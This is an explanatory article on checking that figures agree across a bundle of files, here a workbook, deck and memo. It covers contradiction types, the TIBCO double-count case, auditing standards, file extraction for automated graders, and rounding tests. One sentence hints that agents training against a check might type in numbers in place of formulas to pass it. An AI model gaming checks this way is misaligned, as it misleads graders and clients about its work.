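# Cross-file consistency checks for multi-file professional deliverables

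## What must agree across the files of a professional deliverable?

A cross-file consistency check tests whether all the files in a *bundle*, the set delivered together for one piece of work, can be true at once. Bankers, consultants, auditors and lawyers seldom deliver a single document. A client who asks what a company is worth will usually get a spreadsheet with the calculations, a slide deck with the main results and a memo with the argument, and many of the same figures appear in each. Two statements in different files that cannot both be true form a *cross-file contradiction*, and either one may look correct to someone who reads only that file.

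The check matters to AI research because AI agents, language models that carry out tasks using tools such as a code interpreter, now produce whole bundles of files. Lau, Dücker and colleagues (2026), in *BankerToolBench*, gave agents 100 tasks from the daily work of junior investment bankers, many of which require several files, and found that inconsistency between files was among the main obstacles. Comparing or training these agents requires grading their work. In *file-by-file grading*, the grader scores each file separately, while in *bundle grading*, one grader can read and compare all of them. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DeliverBench*, which tests agents on projects such as financial due diligence and contract drafting, point out that separate scores do not establish that the files agree.

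### An invented bundle

Suppose that an analyst values a software company and delivers a workbook, a deck and a memo with these contents:

| | Workbook | Deck | Memo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 revenue | $412.3647 million | "$412m revenue" | "$0.41bn revenue" |
| 2026 EBITDA | $86.0 million | – | – |
| EBITDA margin | rising each year (86.0 ÷ 412.3647 = 20.9% in 2026) | "22% margin" | "margins are falling" |
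| Discount rate | 9.5% | – | "10% discount rate" |

EBITDA is earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortisation, a rough measure of what the business earns from its operations. The margin is EBITDA as a share of revenue. The discount rate is the yearly percentage by which the analyst reduces future cash to get its value today, so a higher rate means a lower valuation.

The three revenue figures are one figure at three levels of rounding. The margins and the discount rates are where the trouble lies.

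### Kinds of contradiction

The most obvious kind of inconsistency is two different values for the same thing. For example, the deck lists a margin of 22%, but the workbook's figures yield 20.9%, a difference that ordinary rounding doesn't explain.

That 22% might have an innocent origin, though. If whoever made the deck added back $4.7 million of one-off restructuring costs, EBITDA becomes $90.7 million and the margin 22.0%. Both margins are then right, each under a *different definition*, and the fault is the missing word "adjusted". A *different period* has the same effect. Lau and colleagues report a pitch book in which one slide gave revenue for the last twelve months as $189.5 billion and a table on the neighbouring slide gave $201.0 billion, marked as the actual figure for 2025. Their automated grader failed the deck on that point. Two different twelve-month windows could in principle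 produce both numbers, but a reader who finds revenue stated twice, $11.5 billion apart and with no reconciliation, has no way to know. (Both slides belonged to one file. The same thing happens between files, where it is harder to spot.)

A *stale version* is information that was once correct but has since been replaced. For example, a client might cut the 2026 forecast to $398 million the evening before delivery, and the analyst might update the workbook but forget the deck. Liu and colleagues describe a financing project in which the client corrects a payment amount. The correction has to reach the schedule that later calculations use, and recording it in a change note is not enough. In the agents' finished packages, they also found a design decision that was still marked as active in the project's decision register after the agent had replaced it. *Pitch Book Version Control*, a guide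 for bankers from the software vendor Macabacus, recommends treating the deck and model as one deliverable and carrying every change of numbers through both in the same round.

Errors of *unit or scale* come more often from the label around a number than from its digits. If the correct figure is $412.4 million, "$0.41bn" is an acceptable rounding, but "$0.41m" is too small by a factor of a thousand. Fewer people will notice the same error in a table cell that shows 412.4 under the heading "$ thousands". One grading criterion in *MBABench-2.0* (2026), a benchmark for financial spreadsheets, requires every assumption to show its unit.

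The discount rates are a case of a *different assumption*. The half-point difference matters because a cash flow that grows by 2.5% a year forever is worth 1 ÷ (0.095 − 0.025), or 14.3 times next year's amount, at a rate of 9.5%, but 13.3 times at 10%, which is almost 7% less. The memo's author could reply that 10% is 9.5% rounded to the nearest whole percent. Whether a grader should accept that depends on rounding arithmetic and on how precisely analysts normally state such rates. Another criterion in *MBABench-2.0* allows each assumption to appear only once in a workbook, since someone may update one copy and overlook the others. A bundle cannot fully meet that standard because the memo has to restate the rate for its readers, and each restatement is another copy that someone may forget to update.

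Sometimes a claim made in words contradicts figures in another file. For example, the sentence "Margins are falling" in a memo contradicts a workbook in which margins are rising. The memo contains no margin figure to match against a cell, so the grader has to work out the trend over several years and compare it with the sentence.

The last case is the *missing caveat*. For example, the workbook might include a note that 2026 revenue assumes the largest customer will renew its contract in March, while the deck and the memo give the revenue figure without that condition. No two sentences strictly conflict, so this case stretches the definition of a contradiction, but someone who reads only the deck will not know that the figure is conditional. In the audit version that Liu and colleagues describe, if the summary records a limitation in the evidence, the detailed workpaper cannot support conclusions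 that ignore it.

### Differences that are legitimate

Good bundles contain many legitimate mismatches, so a checker that flags every mismatch would be useless. Rounding is the most common source, as with the three revenue figures. Figures can also differ because they describe different scenarios. If the memo had said "10% discount rate in the downside case", and the workbook had a downside case at 10%, there would be nothing to correct. Many other mismatches come from dates, since a cash balance at the end of December ought to differ from one at the end of March. Scenario and date differences are legitimate only if the figures are labelled, because otherwise the grader has to guess which scenario or date the author meant.

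### Agreement and correctness

Files that agree with one another may still be wrong. Agreement and correctness vary independently, as the table illustrates with the revenue figure in the invented bundle.

| | The workbook's revenue is right | The workbook's revenue is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The files agree | All three files carry a sound figure. | All three files carry the same error, and a consistency check passes them. |
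| The files disagree | The deck or the memo is wrong, and changing it to match the workbook repairs the bundle. | The deck or the memo may have the right figure, and changing it to match the workbook spreads the error. |

The top right cell is the dangerous one for anybody who relies on consistency alone. Agents easily end up there because they build later files from earlier ones, and Liu and colleagues warn that an early error can persist across several files that are consistent with each other. In the bottom row, a contradiction proves that something is wrong without showing what. *Harness^2* (2026), a paper on the software that surrounds AI agents, still tells graders to count a number that conflicts with another in the same file as a defect, even when they cannot tell which is wrong.

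Finding out which figure is right takes evidence from outside the bundle, or at least some knowledge of the business. Guidance from the American Bankruptcy Institute (ABI) on assessing financial projections includes questions about how accurate the company's earlier projections were, how reliable the historical data are, and whether the numbers make sense, and a perfectly consistent bundle can fail on all three.

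### A deal with two share counts

The 2014 sale of TIBCO Software is an example. *In re TIBCO Software Inc. Stockholders Litigation* (Bouchard, 2015), a Delaware Court of Chancery opinion, describes the sale and takes its facts largely from the suing shareholder's complaint.

When TIBCO, a California software company, put itself up for sale, it and its adviser Goldman Sachs prepared a spreadsheet of its shares for the bidders. The spreadsheet listed about 4.1 million unvested restricted shares on a separate line, although the total for common stock already included them. The private equity firm Vista added the two lines when calculating its bid and so counted those shares twice. Goldman made the same mistake in its presentation to TIBCO's board. At this stage the files agreed, but on a wrong count of 176.8 million shares, which came to $4.244 billion at $24 a share.

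The merger agreement of 27 September contained the correct data, which give 172.7 million shares and a value of $4.144 billion. The gap was 4,147,144 shares, or just under $100 million. Nobody noticed it for eight days, until TIBCO's lawyers circulated a draft of the proxy statement, the document that shareholders receive before they vote, with values computed from the agreement. A Goldman employee compared the draft with the bank's own analysis and wrote that the aggregate value "doesn't look right". The comparison revealed the discrepancy, but the employee suspected the draft, which was correct.

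On the day of the final bids, the sellers found that the same spreadsheet also omitted about 3.7 million shares, and they sent the bidders a corrected version that still contained the double count. The merger agreement had the right share count, but its $116.7 million termination fee was 2.75% of the incorrect $4.244 billion. The fee amount alone doesn't show which total it was calculated from, and a check that compared only share counts would have missed the error.

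The agreement also allowed for legitimate differences in the share count, since companies grant and cancel stock awards between signing and closing. Vista could withdraw over an inaccurate count only if the error added more than $10 million to the price. The double count was worth about ten times that. Shareholders received $24 a share as agreed, and Bouchard dismissed every claim except one against Goldman. The case later settled for an additional $30 million to shareholders, according to *Settlement Approved In Tibco Software Inc., Stockholder Litigation*, a notice from Faruqi & Faruqi, a law firm on the plaintiff's side.

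### Tie-out and the auditing standards

People checked bundles of files by hand long before AI agents produced them. *Tie-out*, or "tick and tie", is the practice of tracing each stated figure to its source and confirming that the two match. DFIN (2025), a vendor of financial reporting software, explains "tick" as checking an item off and "tie" as reconciling it. In investment banks, the associate does much of this work on the analyst's model before any figure reaches a client. IB Interview Questions, a site for people applying to such jobs, lists checks that inputs match source documents and that assumptions are consistent across tabs. It adds that the senior banker then considers whether the result is reasonable but doesn't go through every formula. This division of labour roughly matches the distinction between checking that files agree and checking that their contents are correct.

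Auditors have a formal duty to check for this kind of consistency. A company's annual report contains the audited financial statements and what auditors call "other information", such as a chairman's statement and management's commentary. *ISA 720 (Revised), The Auditor's Responsibilities Relating to Other Information* (2015), from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), requires the auditor to first establish which documents make up the annual report. The auditor then reads the other information and considers whether it is materially inconsistent with the financial statements or with what the auditor learned during the audit. "Material" means, in essence, large or important enough to influence a reader's decisions.

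Much of the detail in the standard would be useful to someone designing automated graders. Auditors don't have to compare every figure. They use judgment to choose which ones to check, considering each figure's significance, relative size and sensitivity. The standard's example of a sensitive item is share-based pay for senior managers. The standard allows less experienced staff to match amounts that are meant to be identical. Auditors also consider whether a difference in wording implies a difference in meaning. Leaving out or obscuring something readers need for a proper understanding, such as a caveat, is also a misstatement.

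Under the IAASB standard, an auditor who finds an inconsistency between the audited financial statements and the other information discusses it with management. The auditor then decides whether the error is in the other information, the financial statements, or the auditor's own understanding of the company. Management may also show that the two reflect a valid difference of judgment.

The American counterpart is AS 2710, a standard of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of listed companies. It also requires the auditor to read the other information and consider whether it is materially inconsistent with the financial statements, but it does not require the auditor to corroborate that information. A footnote adds that merely reading the information is an inadequate basis for an opinion on it. A clean result therefore means that the auditor found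 no material conflict, and does not guarantee that the chairman's statement is true. Neither standard covers prospectuses for new securities, and the PCAOB's auditing interpretation *AI 20* excludes websites because they are a means of distribution, not documents.

### The vocabulary of grading

In grading AI work, a *rubric* is a set of written requirements. Each requirement is a *rubric criterion*, which the grader marks as met or unmet or scores on a short scale. For the invented bundle, one criterion would be "The 2026 margin in the deck matches the workbook." Lau and colleagues had bankers write an average of 150 criteria per task, with internal consistency and technical correctness as separate categories.

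An *answer key* is a set of reference values, or a complete reference solution, against which the grader compares a file. Keys work well for facts such as last year's revenue and badly for matters of judgment. *One Analyst Is Not Ground Truth* (Lu, Li et al., 2026) graded valuation models that different professional analysts had built for the same companies, using one analyst's model as the key for another's. The median score was 0.33 out of 1. The analysts' discount rates differed by a median of 1.47 percentage points, so 9.5% and 10% would both be reasonable for one company. A cross-file check needs no key, because the grader can establish that the workbook and the memo use different rates without judging what the rate should be. However, the check cannot detect an error that all the files share.

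A *deterministic check* is a test run by code that gives the same result every time on the same files, such as a script that confirms a balance sheet balances. A *model judge* is a language model that grades the work against a rubric. Lu and colleagues score a financial model on 56 items. They use deterministic checks for 29, a model judge for 23, and numerical rules, such as whether a value falls within the range that professionals use, for the other four.

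An *agentic judge* is a model judge that can open files, run code and use other tools before it decides. Lau and colleagues use one that has the same software and data tools as the agents whose work it grades. In the invented bundle, a script could catch the 22% margin if someone specified which cell and slide to compare. A model judge could see that "margins are falling" is false if it were given the yearly margins. An agentic judge can open the workbook, compute each year's margin and compare the results with the memo's sentence, provided that it chooses to check the claim.

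## How does a grader read comparable figures from spreadsheets, slides and documents?

To compare the margin in the deck with the margin in the workbook, a grader first has to get both numbers out of their files. Excel, PowerPoint and Word files are ZIP archives of smaller files written in XML, a text format that wraps each piece of content in labelled tags. One of these smaller files may hold a number's value, another the rule for displaying it, and a third the chart that plots it. An *extractor* is a program that turns all this into plain text, usually for a language model to read. Li (2026), in *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models*, ran ten widely used extractors on test files with marked text planted in known places. Every extractor either returned text that a person viewing the document would not see or dropped text that the person would see.

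### Spreadsheets

A calculated cell holds a formula and a *cached value*, the result from the last time a program calculated it. In the invented workbook, the cell for the 2026 margin might hold the formula =F15/F8 and a cached value of 0.20855, which Excel displays as 20.9%.

Agents often build workbooks with openpyxl, a Python library that reads and writes Excel files without Excel. It can write a formula into a cell but cannot calculate it, so the cached value stays empty. A person who opens the file in Excel won't notice, because Excel calculates the result on opening. A grading script that reads the same file with openpyxl gets the text "=F15/F8" or, if it is set to read results instead of formulas, a blank. If an agent opens a finished workbook in openpyxl, changes a single input and saves it, the cached values of all its formulas disappear too.

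A grader can fix this by recalculating the workbook before reading it. LibreOffice, a free office suite, can open a workbook without showing a window, calculate the formulas and save a copy with the results filled in. The results may still differ from Excel's, because LibreOffice does not support every Excel function and links to other workbooks may fail on the grader's machine. A cached value can also be out of date, for example if someone switched off automatic calculation in Excel and then changed an input. The grader should therefore keep the formula, the cached value and the recalculated value. The formula also shows whether the workbook calculates the margin or contains a typed-in number, which matters if agents are training against the check.

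Number formats can also cause misreadings. In one of Li's test workbooks, a cell stores 1,000,000, but its format divides by a thousand for display, so Excel shows $1,000. Six of the seven spreadsheet extractors returned 1,000,000, and only Apache Tika applied the format. Li found formats that materially change the displayed value in 7% of 917 real spreadsheets from public document collections. Bankers' workbooks may well use them more often, since financial models commonly show figures in thousands or millions.

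Suppose the invented workbook stores revenue as 412,364,700 and displays it as 412.4 under the heading "$ millions". An extractor that ignores the number format returns 412,364,700 under "$ millions", which is $412 trillion if taken literally. The grader would then report a scale error, even though the workbook displays the figure correctly.

A workbook's layout also carries information, and *FinSheet-Bench* (Ravnik, Ličen and colleagues, 2026) lists what is lost when openpyxl converts the workbook to plain text. A merged cell keeps its content only in the top left corner, so a heading that spans three columns labels only one. Bold type and borders, which often mark subtotals, disappear. Hidden rows and columns look the same as visible ones.

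About 6% of Li's spreadsheets had a hidden sheet with content. A grader that skips such a sheet may lose the inputs behind the visible results. If it reads the sheet as part of the delivered results, it may flag an abandoned forecast as a contradiction. It makes sense to extract the figures and mark them as hidden.

*Named ranges* are more helpful because the grader can see from them what a number means. They are labels that an author attaches to cells, such as "discount_rate" for cell C7 of the assumptions sheet. A name can point to the wrong cell, though, for instance after someone copies a sheet and forgets to update the name.

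### Slides

PowerPoint stores a slide as a set of shapes with coordinates and no reading order, so each extractor has to choose one. Li made a slide with four text boxes in two rows, and only one of the five PowerPoint extractors returned them in the order a person would read them. This matters for figures because designers often put a large number in one box and its label in another. If a slide shows "$412m" and "22%" side by side, with "revenue" and "margin" underneath, even the correct order gives "$412m, 22%, revenue, margin". The grader therefore needs the boxes' positions to pair each number with its label.

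Tables on slides are easier to read because every cell has a row and a column, but their numbers are usually typed or pasted text, with no formula to show where they came from.

A PowerPoint chart normally stores its data both in an embedded workbook, which is used for editing, and in a cached copy in the chart's XML, from which PowerPoint draws the chart. In the earlier example, the client cuts the 2026 forecast from $412 million to $398 million. If a script updates the embedded workbook but not the cached copy, the slide still shows a column for $412 million. A grader that reads only the embedded workbook finds $398 million, which matches the revised model, and passes a deck that shows the client the old number. The grader therefore needs to read the cached copy when checking consistency with other files, and a difference between the cached copy and the workbook is itself a defect.

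If someone pastes a chart in as a picture, the file doesn't contain the chart's data. Only a *vision model*, a language model that also accepts images, can recover the figures from the pixels.

PowerPoint files also contain text that the audience never sees. Of the 312 presentations in Li's sample, 71% had speaker notes and 5% had text outside the visible slide. An outdated figure can easily remain in either place.

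### Word documents and PDFs

Numbers in running text are usually easy to find, but it may be harder to tell what they refer to. The memo's "10% discount rate" could come two paragraphs after the words "in the downside case", and a program that collects only the sentence around each number would miss those words.

Word keeps footnotes, headers and footers in separate internal files, and some extractors read only the main text. Two of the six Word extractors in Li's test, python-docx and unstructured, dropped footnotes, headers, footers and text boxes by default. Of 1,000 real Word documents, 13% had footnotes and 12% had text boxes. If the memo's author had put the caveat about the largest customer's contract in a footnote, a grader using one of those two extractors would wrongly report that the caveat was missing.

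All six extractors also joined adjacent pieces of text without adding a space. Li tested this with a word split in two, but the same behaviour would turn "412" followed by a typed superscript footnote number "1" into "4121".

A PDF exported from Word or PowerPoint normally has a *text layer* with the exact digits and their positions on the page. It may not record a table's rows and columns, so the extractor has to work them out from those positions. A scanned PDF is a picture of a page. Some scans also have a text layer from optical character recognition, software that converts pictures of text into characters, and that layer can contain a wrong digit even when the page image is right.

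Image quality considerably affects how well models parse documents. *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* (2026) tested 58 models on the same 1,475 pages in clean, digitally degraded and real-world versions. One model, Logics-Parsing-v2, scored 76.4 out of 100 on the clean pages, 73.9 on the degraded ones and 67.6 on the real-world ones.

### Turning figures into quantity records

An extracted number is of little use until the grader knows what it measures. A *quantity record* stores the figure with its entity (the company or business unit it describes), metric, period, scenario, unit, displayed precision and location. The records for the invented bundle might look like this, with made-up locations and the software company as the entity in every row.

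| Figure as shown | Metric | Period | Scenario | Unit | Shown to the nearest | Location |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 412.3647 | Revenue | 2026 | Base case | $ million | $100 | Workbook, Forecast F8 |
| 86.0 | EBITDA | 2026 | Base case | $ million | $0.1 million | Workbook, Forecast F15 |
| 20.9% | EBITDA margin | 2026 | Base case | % of revenue | 0.1 point | Workbook, Forecast F16 |
| 9.5% | Discount rate | Whole forecast | Base case | % a year | 0.1 point | Workbook, Assumptions C7 |
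| "$412m revenue" | Revenue | 2026 | Not stated | $ million | $1 million | Deck, slide 4 |
| "22% margin" | EBITDA margin, possibly adjusted | 2026 | Not stated | % of revenue | 1 point | Deck, slide 4 |
| "$0.41bn revenue" | Revenue | 2026 | Not stated | $ billion | $10 million | Memo, page 1 |
| "margins are falling" | Direction of EBITDA margin | Years not stated | Not stated | – | – | Memo, page 2 |
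| "10% discount rate" | Discount rate | Whole forecast | Not stated | % a year | 1 point | Memo, page 3 |

Each field prevents a different mistake. Without the entity, the grader might compare the company's margin with that of a competitor in the same deck. Without the period and the scenario, it might compare a 2026 base-case figure with a 2027 or downside-case figure. Without the unit, it might read $0.41 billion and $412 million as 0.41 and 412, which differ by a factor of about a thousand. The displayed precision determines how large a difference rounding can explain, and the location lets a person check the original.

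A grader can also explain away a real contradiction if it looks for matching values before deciding what they mean. The margins in the invented workbook rise every year, so a later year might well show 22.0%. A grader searching the workbook for something close to the deck's 22% would find that cell, conclude that the slide refers to the later year, and report that the files agree. If it had already recorded the slide's figure as a 2026 margin, it would have to compare that figure with the workbook's 2026 margin of 20.9%.

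When the text doesn't specify a field, such as the scenario, the grader should record it as missing rather than assume the base case. The two discount rates might differ because they belong to different scenarios, and a grader who assumes the base case too early would miss that explanation.

Records also keep the number of comparisons manageable. *Document-Level Tabular Numerical Cross-Checking* (2025) checks company reports by finding the figures that mean the same thing and then comparing their values. A typical report contains thousands of figures, and so millions of possible pairs. Even a bundle with 300 figures has 44,850 pairs, and nearly all of them combine unrelated figures, such as a tax rate and a share count. With complete records, the grader only has to compare the few pairs whose figures describe the same thing.

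US regulators already require listed companies to file their accounts in XBRL, a format that attaches a machine-readable label to each figure. *AUDITFLOW* (2026), a system for checking such filings, looks up figures by accounting concept and reporting period, then tests whether they match the values that the filing and the accounting rules imply. In these filings the company has already filled in much of the record for each figure, whereas in a deck or memo the grader has to infer it from headings and nearby sentences.

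### Parsing, looking or writing code

Graders can parse a file's structure, look at rendered pages with a vision model, or use an agentic judge that writes its own extraction code.

Parsing gives exact digits, formulas and cell addresses, and Li estimates that it costs roughly a hundredth as much as rendering a document and reading it with a vision model. Parsing misses anything that exists only in a picture, and often misses what the Office application adds when it displays the file, such as number formats. The grader in *Mind the Gap* (2026), a Microsoft Research benchmark based on a Chinese exam in office software, checks 7,118 criteria by code, mostly by reading the XML directly. It has to run Microsoft Office for some chart and formatting checks, and the same file is certain to get the same score only if the versions of Windows and Office, the fonts and the regional settings stay fixed.

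A vision model working from rendered pages sees roughly what the client sees, including number formats, pasted pictures and the position of a label under its number. It cannot see formulas, hidden sheets or digits that the display rounds away. Wide worksheets break across pages, which can leave a row's label on one page and its 2026 figure on another. If a chart has no data labels, the model has to estimate values from the axis, and it is hard to tell a 20.9% column from a 22% column that way.

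An agentic judge can combine the two. Dücker, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments*, argue for this approach because converting files to text or images loses formulas, layout data and references between files. Their judge, Gandalf, works on a temporary copy of the files, so it can recalculate a workbook without altering the original. Lau and colleagues use Gandalf to grade bankers' tasks.

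The judge's code usually calls the same libraries as other extractors, so if it reads a workbook with openpyxl and doesn't recalculate, it gets the same blanks. Two runs may also produce different code and so different figures. The judge can also miss a figure because it never opened the right slide.

So far, there is only weak evidence that opening the original files helps a grader trace figures. Dücker and colleagues compared several judges with human bankers on 227 criteria that involve following a value from one place in a deliverable to another. Gandalf, which can open the files, gave the wrong verdict on 15.4% of them, and Archipelago, which receives text from a commercial extraction service, on 14.5%. Both were wrong on about 5% of criteria about a single stated value, so tracing a value was about three times as error-prone as checking one in place. These are errors in the final verdicts,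 so they include bad judgment as well as bad reading.

### How accurate is extraction?

*Office Comprehension Benchmark* (Shaik, Gomes and colleagues, 2026), from Microsoft, is the broadest test on original Office files. It put 902 questions about 240 Word, Excel and PowerPoint files to three AI systems through their public chat websites in April and May 2026. Each question concerned one element of a file, such as a table or a chart, and human annotators had checked the answers. Three model judges voted on whether each response stated the required facts. The table shows the percentage of facts stated correctly, with separate figures for the main Excel categories and for people who answered most of the same questions.

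| Questions about | Number of questions | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 Thinking | Gemini 3.1 Pro | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excel, all | 281 | 71.1 | 72.6 | 61.0 | 45.9 |
| Excel, registered tables | 72 | 81 | 86 | 78 | – |
| Excel, table-like ranges | 133 | 58 | 55 | 48 | – |
| Excel, formulas | 15 | 76 | 80 | 44 | – |
| PowerPoint, all | 238 | 86.6 | 85.9 | 64.9 | 68.3 |
| Word, all | 383 | 91.5 | 68.7 | 55.3 | 78.6 |

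A table-like range is a block of cells laid out like a table but not registered as one in Excel, so the reader has to infer which heading belongs to which number. Shaik and colleagues describe it as the most common form of structured data in real workbooks, and most financial models are laid out this way. An accuracy of 48% to 58% on these ranges is a bad sign for graders, though the questions can require some calculation as well as reading.

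The Word results are less worrying than they look, because GPT-5.5 lost most of its points on things like fonts, headers and hyperlinks. It got 96% on tables and 100% on plain text. It got only 27% on text boxes, which sometimes contain figures, but there were just nine such questions. The human participants had general office skills and no particular financial expertise, and only one person answered each question. Shaik and colleagues write that all three systems beat the participants in every application, but in their own results Gemini did not do so on PowerPoint, and neither Gemini nor GPT-5.5 did on Word.

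The benchmark also has 120 harder questions that require professional analysis. Those that combined a Word file with an Excel file were among the most error-prone, although there were only eight. Some models dropped values or mixed them up between documents. In another case, a model gave a company's revenue as $2,949 million instead of the $2,977 million in the annual report.

Ravnik and colleagues tested models on 24 synthetic financial workbooks based on real private equity spreadsheets. The three best models answered 93.6% of simple lookup questions correctly. Most models did much worse on large workbooks. On the largest, accuracy across all question types averaged 48.6% over the ten configurations, although Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 82%. The scoring was also generous for a consistency check. It could accept a number up to 5% off, so an answer of $398 million instead of $412 million might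 have counted as correct.

The newest results on reading pages come from *ParseBench-2* (Doulcet, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026), which tested 44 configurations of parsers and models on 4,317 pages. The best parser scored 94.6 out of 100 on tables and 92.6 on charts. The best general-purpose model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored almost as high on tables (94.1) but only 74.1 on charts. Across all configurations, chart scores ranged from 1.2 to 92.6, and several systems described the charts in words without extracting the data. The benchmark comes from LlamaIndex, which makes the winning parser, so its ranking deserves some caution. One misleading error is meant to lower a page's score by at least ten points, so the scores aren't simple percentages of correct numbers.

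None of these tests scores complete quantity records. A model may read "22%" correctly but assign it to the wrong year, which would make the comparison wrong without lowering the model's extraction score.

### How misreading changes the verdict

Small error rates add up because each comparison depends on two readings. Suppose a bundle has 40 pairs of figures that should match, two of which conflict, and the grader reads each figure correctly 95% of the time. If the errors are independent, it reads both figures in a pair correctly about 90% of the time (0.95 × 0.95). Of the 38 pairs that do match, it will misread at least one figure in 3.7 on average, and most of those will look like contradictions. The false alarms then outnumber the real contradictions by almost two to one. At 99% accuracy per figure, false alarms fall to an average of 0.8.

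Before blaming the agent, the grader needs to find out whether a mismatch is in the files or in its own reading. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) makes this distinction for failed arithmetic checks on invoices and bank statements, where either the document or the software that read it may be wrong. In the invented bundle, the grader could reread both figures at their recorded locations using a different method, such as a rendered image of the slide and a recalculated copy of the workbook. If the slide still shows 22% and the workbook still gives 20.9%, the contradiction is almost certainly in the files.

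Errors that hide a contradiction are harder to catch because nothing prompts a second look. The most likely one is a missed figure. If the extractor skips a text box containing the memo's 10% discount rate, the grader can't compare that rate with the workbook's 9.5%, and a carelessly written check will report no contradictions. The check should report that it found no discount rate in the memo.

A language model that reads all the files together can also attribute one file's number to another, much as the systems in Microsoft's test mixed up values between documents. If it attributes the workbook's 20.9% to the deck, it will miss the contradiction between the two files. Extracting each file's records separately, before the model has seen the other files, prevents this.

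## When do two figures or statements contradict each other?

Two figures contradict each other if they describe the same quantity and no single value could lie behind both. Starting from the quantity records described in the last section, a grader can test for this in four steps:

1. Pair records from different files that have the same entity, metric, period and scenario.
2. Convert both figures to the same unit.
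3. Compare them, allowing for rounding.
4. Give the pair one of four labels.

| Label | When it applies | Example from the invented bundle |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing | One value could lie behind both figures | Revenue in the workbook, deck and memo |
| Contradicting | No value could | The 2026 margin in the workbook and the deck, if both use the same definition |
| Not comparable | The records describe different things, or lack a field that the grader needs | The deck's 2026 margin and the workbook's 2027 margin |
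| Missing | A file ought to contain the item and the grader cannot find it | The condition attached to 2026 revenue, in the deck and the memo |

The last two labels stop a grader from counting a check it never ran as a pass. *Reclassified to Conform* (2026), which builds tables of companies' accounts from their filings and then re-checks the totals, uses similar labels. In a random sample of 597 statements, 99.9% of the checks that ran passed, exactly or within rounding. But another 19,668 checks, 29% of the total, could not run, mostly because no filing specified how the total should add up. The pass rate alone would overstate how much the method had verified.

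### Pairing figures before comparing them

The grader should decide which figures belong together before it looks at their values. In *Towards automating Numerical Consistency Checks in Financial Reports*, Hillebrand, Deußer and colleagues (2022) describe a system, built with the accounting firm PwC, that links figures in the text of German financial reports to the same items in the balance sheet and income statement. They removed the numbers before pairing because a model trained with them might just learn to match equal figures. *Document-Level Tabular Numerical Cross-Checking* replaces every number with a placeholder for the same reason.

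Pairing figures is the hard part, because almost all possible pairs are unrelated. The German reports had about 500 unrelated pairs for every related one, and the Chinese auditors' reports in the later study had more than 73,000. The later system therefore works in two stages. A small language model turns each figure's context into a list of numbers, and the system discards pairs whose lists are too dissimilar. A larger model then examines the remaining pairs one at a time.

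On the auditors' reports, 87% of the pairs this system identified were correct, and it found 87% of the true pairs. An earlier system, AutoCheck, scored about 75% on both measures and still cut auditors' working hours by 52–68%. However, an average report in the study has 1,130 true pairs, so the newer system would miss about 150 of them and propose about 150 wrong ones. Most wrong pairs will have different values and so look like contradictions. A bundle with a few hundred figures would produce fewer errors, though its headings may be less regular than those of an auditor's report.

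*Reclassified to Conform* had this problem on a small scale. In a second set of 96 statements, all 15 failed totals came from General Electric and Berkshire Hathaway, whose statements show more than one entity side by side. Either the model had treated a breakdown row as a separate line, or the parts of the total were in another column.

It therefore makes sense to record pairing errors separately from arithmetic errors. *NumTrace* (2026), an audit of AI agents that answer questions about company filings, checks each number in three ways. The value check compares the number's digits and arithmetic with the source, the binding check tests whether the number refers to what the claim is about, and the support check tests whether an authoritative source backs both. If a deck gives a 22% margin for 2026 but the figure came from the workbook's 2027 column, it would pass the value check and fail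 the binding check.

### The rounding test

Once the grader has a pair, it converts both figures to the same unit. An error in this step can make correct files appear to contradict each other. *Verify by Doing* (Lin, Chen et al., 2026) describes a grader that writes and runs programs to inspect agents' work. In one task, it compared two workbooks, one showing spending rates as decimal fractions and the other as percentages. A program that compared 0.5 with 50 without converting them would report a discrepancy where there was none.

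Suppose that a file shows a figure *a*, rounded to the nearest unit *u*. The exact value lies somewhere between *a* − *u*/2 and *a* + *u*/2, which is the figure's *rounding interval*. A second figure *b*, rounded to the nearest *v*, has an interval from *b* − *v*/2 to *b* + *v*/2. One exact value can lie behind both figures only if the intervals overlap. They overlap if the distance between their centres is no more than half of one width plus half of the other:

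|*a* − *b*| ≤ (*u* + *v*)/2

A workbook cell that the grader reads at full precision has a unit of zero.

In the invented bundle, the deck gives $412m, to the nearest $1 million, and the memo gives $0.41bn, to the nearest $10 million. The figures agree because the $2 million gap between them is within the rounding allowance of $5.5 million. If the memo had given $0.42bn, the gap would be $8 million and the figures would contradict each other, even though they would differ by less than 2%.

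In one case from the German reports, the text gives a company's cash as EUR 0.6 million and the balance sheet gives EUR 645,050.74. The gap of about EUR 45,000 is close to the allowance of EUR 50,000 but within it.

The formula is too loose when the gap exactly equals the allowance. It passes $0.41bn against $0.42bn because $415 million is at the edge of both intervals. But consistent rounding would turn $415 million into only one of those figures, so two figures rounded to the same unit should normally be identical. They can differ if two programs round halves differently. For example, Excel rounds 8.5 to 9, while Python's standard rounding function returns 8.

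With three or more files, the grader has to compare every pair of figures. For example, $408m and $412m both agree with $0.41bn but contradict each other. If every pair agrees, at least one value fits all the figures.

Sometimes it is unclear what unit a figure was rounded to. "$400m" agrees with $412m if the author rounded to the nearest hundred million, but contradicts it if the author rounded to the nearest million. The grader can check how the author rounds elsewhere in the same file, and a word such as "about" is a reason to assume the coarser unit.

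This allowance is much narrower than the tolerances graders use with an answer key. In one of Lau and colleagues' tasks, a merger model, the key for total funding is $122,625.8 million, and the grader accepts anything within $6,130 million, or about 5%. One agent passed with a total of $119,332.1 million. A 5% tolerance is reasonable if two people may build the model differently. But if the agent had put its own total in the workbook and the key's total in the deck, each would have passed on its own, and the client would have received two totals $3.3 billion apart.

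### Figures calculated from other figures

The deck's 22% margin also has to be consistent with EBITDA and revenue. For two positive figures, the lowest possible ratio is the lowest numerator divided by the highest denominator, and the highest possible ratio is the highest numerator divided by the lowest denominator.

An EBITDA reported as $86.0 million could be anything from $85.95 million to $86.05 million. Dividing by the exact revenue of $412.3647 million gives a margin between 20.84% and 20.87%. If the grader had only the memo's revenue of $0.41bn, the range would widen to between 20.7% and 21.2%. The deck's 22% could be anything from 21.5% to 22.5%, so it contradicts the other figures in both cases. With the exact revenue, EBITDA would have to be at least $88.7 million for the margin to round to 22%.

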